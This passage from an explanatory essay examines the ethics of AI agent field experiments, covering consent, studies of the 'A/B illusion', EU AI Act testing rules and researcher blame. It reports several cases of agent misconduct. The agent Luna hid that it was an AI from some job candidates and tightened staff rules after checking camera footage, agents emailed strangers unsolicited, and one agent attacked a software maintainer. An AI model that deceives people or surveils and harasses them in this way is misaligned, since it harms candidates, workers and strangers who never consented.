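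The second reader also drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok, who suggested that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. Researchers could ask a forum's members in general terms whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments. AI Village could ask the charities in a network whether they would accept occasional messages from agents. Charities that agreed would still not know when a message was coming, and the agents could avoid contacting the others.

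### Whether people judge experiments too harshly

Defenders of experiments worry that people criticise a careful study but ignore an untested product that does the same thing to everyone. Meyer (2015), a bioethicist and lawyer, called this tendency the A/B illusion, after the A/B tests in which companies compare two versions of a service.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept both of the options it compares. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read a short story and rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Printing the precautions on every doctor's badge scored 3.93 on average, and hanging posters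 in every treatment room scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one method or the other, to compare them, scored 2.74.

None of the stories specified whether anyone would ask for consent. Meyer and colleagues classified the participants' comments in four studies. Of those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy made that complaint, although the policy gave patients no more choice than the experiment did.

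Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn ran six studies for *Critical Condition* and reached a different conclusion. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception and was run without consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than they rejected the policy.

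Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explained how Meyer and colleagues' result could arise without any dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Serving everyone either dessert would draw objections from 30%, but choosing between them at random would draw objections from 60%. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy each person likes less. For seven of the nine scenarios, the paper's estimates were 3.44 for the less-liked policy and 3.48 for the experiment, so the aversion disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues considered the other two scenarios flawed, partly because the hospital director in the experiment knows of two safety measures and withholds one from each patient.

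In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues, including Meyer, then had 1,955 people rate all three options, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Scenario | Average for each person's less-liked policy | Average for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 |
| Choice of blood pressure drug | 3.86 | 3.47 |
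| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 |

The experiment scored lower in four of the five scenarios. Across all five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best option. Some people seem to hold experiments to a stricter standard, though many do not.

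These findings would answer criticism of some agent studies, but not of most of those in dispute. Suppose a company is about to let an agent deal with all its suppliers, and first tries it on a random half of them. Anyone who objects to the trial but not to the full launch is probably under the A/B illusion, because the trial exposes fewer suppliers and may reveal a fault. AI Village's thank-you emails were different, because no one would have sent them without the experiment. Critics also dislike unsolicited email from agents no matter who runs them, which fits the explanation in *Critical Condition*.

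This debate also shows signs of a stricter standard for experiments. The blog AI Weirdness criticises everyone who lets an unsupervised agent contact people, but says it is "even worse" to do so deliberately as a social experiment. If experiments attract more blame than equally careless products, researchers have a reason to call their next experiment a product. Meyer and colleagues warn that fear of objections may lead policymakers to run their tests in secret or not at all. Andon Labs could avoid some criticism by describing its shop as an ordinary business and publishing nothing, but this would not help its suppliers.

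### European rules on real-world testing

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before an AI system goes on the market or into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from July 27, 2026, left that paragraph unchanged.

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before their release. Testers need the authorities to approve their plan and, outside law enforcement, need participants' informed consent. The article covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and worker management, and the omnibus extended it to certain regulated products, such as toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of other products, such as vehicles. According to Digital Policy Alert, Article 60 began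 to apply on August 2, 2026. The omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which would have started that day for the sensitive uses.

Most agent field experiments fit these rules badly. The exemption is for systems that have not yet been released, whereas AI Village and Andon Labs mostly use models already on sale. Article 60 is for developers checking that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and experiments such as asking agents to perform acts of kindness have a different purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the boundaries between laboratory and real-world testing, and between science and commerce, are often blurred. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers not to assume that the exemptions protect them.

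The Stockholm café is a clearer case because its agent screens and interviews applicants, which are tasks on the high-risk list. Calling the café an experiment would not by itself exempt it.

The Act does hold experiments with high-risk systems to a stricter standard in one respect. A developer testing an unreleased hiring system needs the participants' consent, while an employer using a released one does not need consent from applicants. The difference is reasonable if the released system has had to meet safety requirements that the test version has not. That justification is weaker while those requirements are postponed.

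### The people an agent hires

Andon Labs treats its shop staff more carefully than its agents treat strangers. The company guarantees staff pay and legal protection, and says in Blooloop that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Lichtenberg reports that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities.

The San Francisco shop's first dismissal tested the promise. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, the agent, Luna, first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Staff checked the legal and ethical implications before carrying out the dismissal. A co-founder said they would have intervened if the decision had been wrong, and that a human supervisor might have acted sooner. The worker therefore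 did not lose the job on an agent's judgement alone. But because Luna recommended dismissal after the company's guidance, Andon Labs is at least as responsible for it as any employer would be.

The guarantees do not cover everything that matters to workers. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell some job candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. A candidate who doesn't know that Luna is an AI can't decide whether to take part in the experiment. Claw Times, citing NBC News, reports that Luna tightened the rules on phones after it saw a security camera image of an employee using one. Guaranteed pay does not protect workers from an employer that can check the cameras all day.

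People hired for a single job may have even less say. A painter who worked on the shop told NBC News that its backers were "putting us through their AI experiments" for their own benefit, but finished the job. People who accept paid work give some consent, unlike people who receive unwanted emails, but that consent is weaker if the worker learns about the experiment late or cannot afford to turn the job down.

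### Purpose, foresight and blame

Luna has written that it "owns the outcomes" of the shop, and that if the shop fails, the failure will be Luna's own. That would not help an injured supplier, because Luna has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes the related point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that describing agents as "going rogue" may obscure the human decisions behind an incident.

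In the same article, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the UK institute's hacking test with the failed evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He says they all lacked monitoring, and that "You just don't test without monitoring." That slightly overstates the problem with the UK test, where general network monitoring eventually raised the alarm, though nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Martin thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough for testing. He thinks the larger question is who is responsible when businesses release agents into general use, and says that the people who create agents and give them tasks must answer for what the agents do.

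That principle makes researchers and customers answerable alike. Whether researchers are more to blame for the same harm depends partly on what they could foresee. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check an outgoing email and 10 seconds to read an unwanted one. Checking 300 emails would take two and a half hours and save strangers at most 50 minutes, so the formula would not require it on grounds of time alone. But if one email in a thousand misled someone into losing $1,000, the expected loss from 300 emails would be $300. That is more than the cost of checking them at $40 an hour, which is $100.

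Willison's objection applies even with the first set of figures. The formula counts a minute of a stranger's time the same as a minute of a researcher's, although the stranger never agreed to give up that time.

Researchers usually have a better idea of the probability of harm (P) than customers do. They often choose an experiment because they expect the agent to fail, and they may have read transcripts of earlier failures. A customer may reasonably believe that a product works as advertised. This difference depends on what each person knows, not on whether the activity is called an experiment. A customer who turns off the approval step after reading about agents deleting databases can foresee the next deletion about as well as a researcher can.

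Useful public findings are a better reason than private convenience for imposing a small burden on people. However, *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises Stéphane Baele's "instrumentalisation problem", that researchers who don't seek consent treat people merely as means. A customer's agent that places an order also uses the supplier, but it offers a sale in return. An agent that emails a stranger for an experiment often offers nothing the stranger wants. Good intentions don't make up for that, though an apology, a quick way to opt out and payment for any real loss would help.

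Researchers can also be easier to hold to account. AI Village's co-founder answered critics publicly, whereas the owner of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer stayed anonymous. According to AI Weirdness, someone claiming to be the owner came forward after six days.

AI Village's history shows how blame can grow with knowledge. In autumn 2025, its staff were in much the same position as a customer who had not watched an agent's email account closely enough. By Christmas they knew about the earlier emails, so they were more to blame for the second round of emails, even though it probably did less harm.
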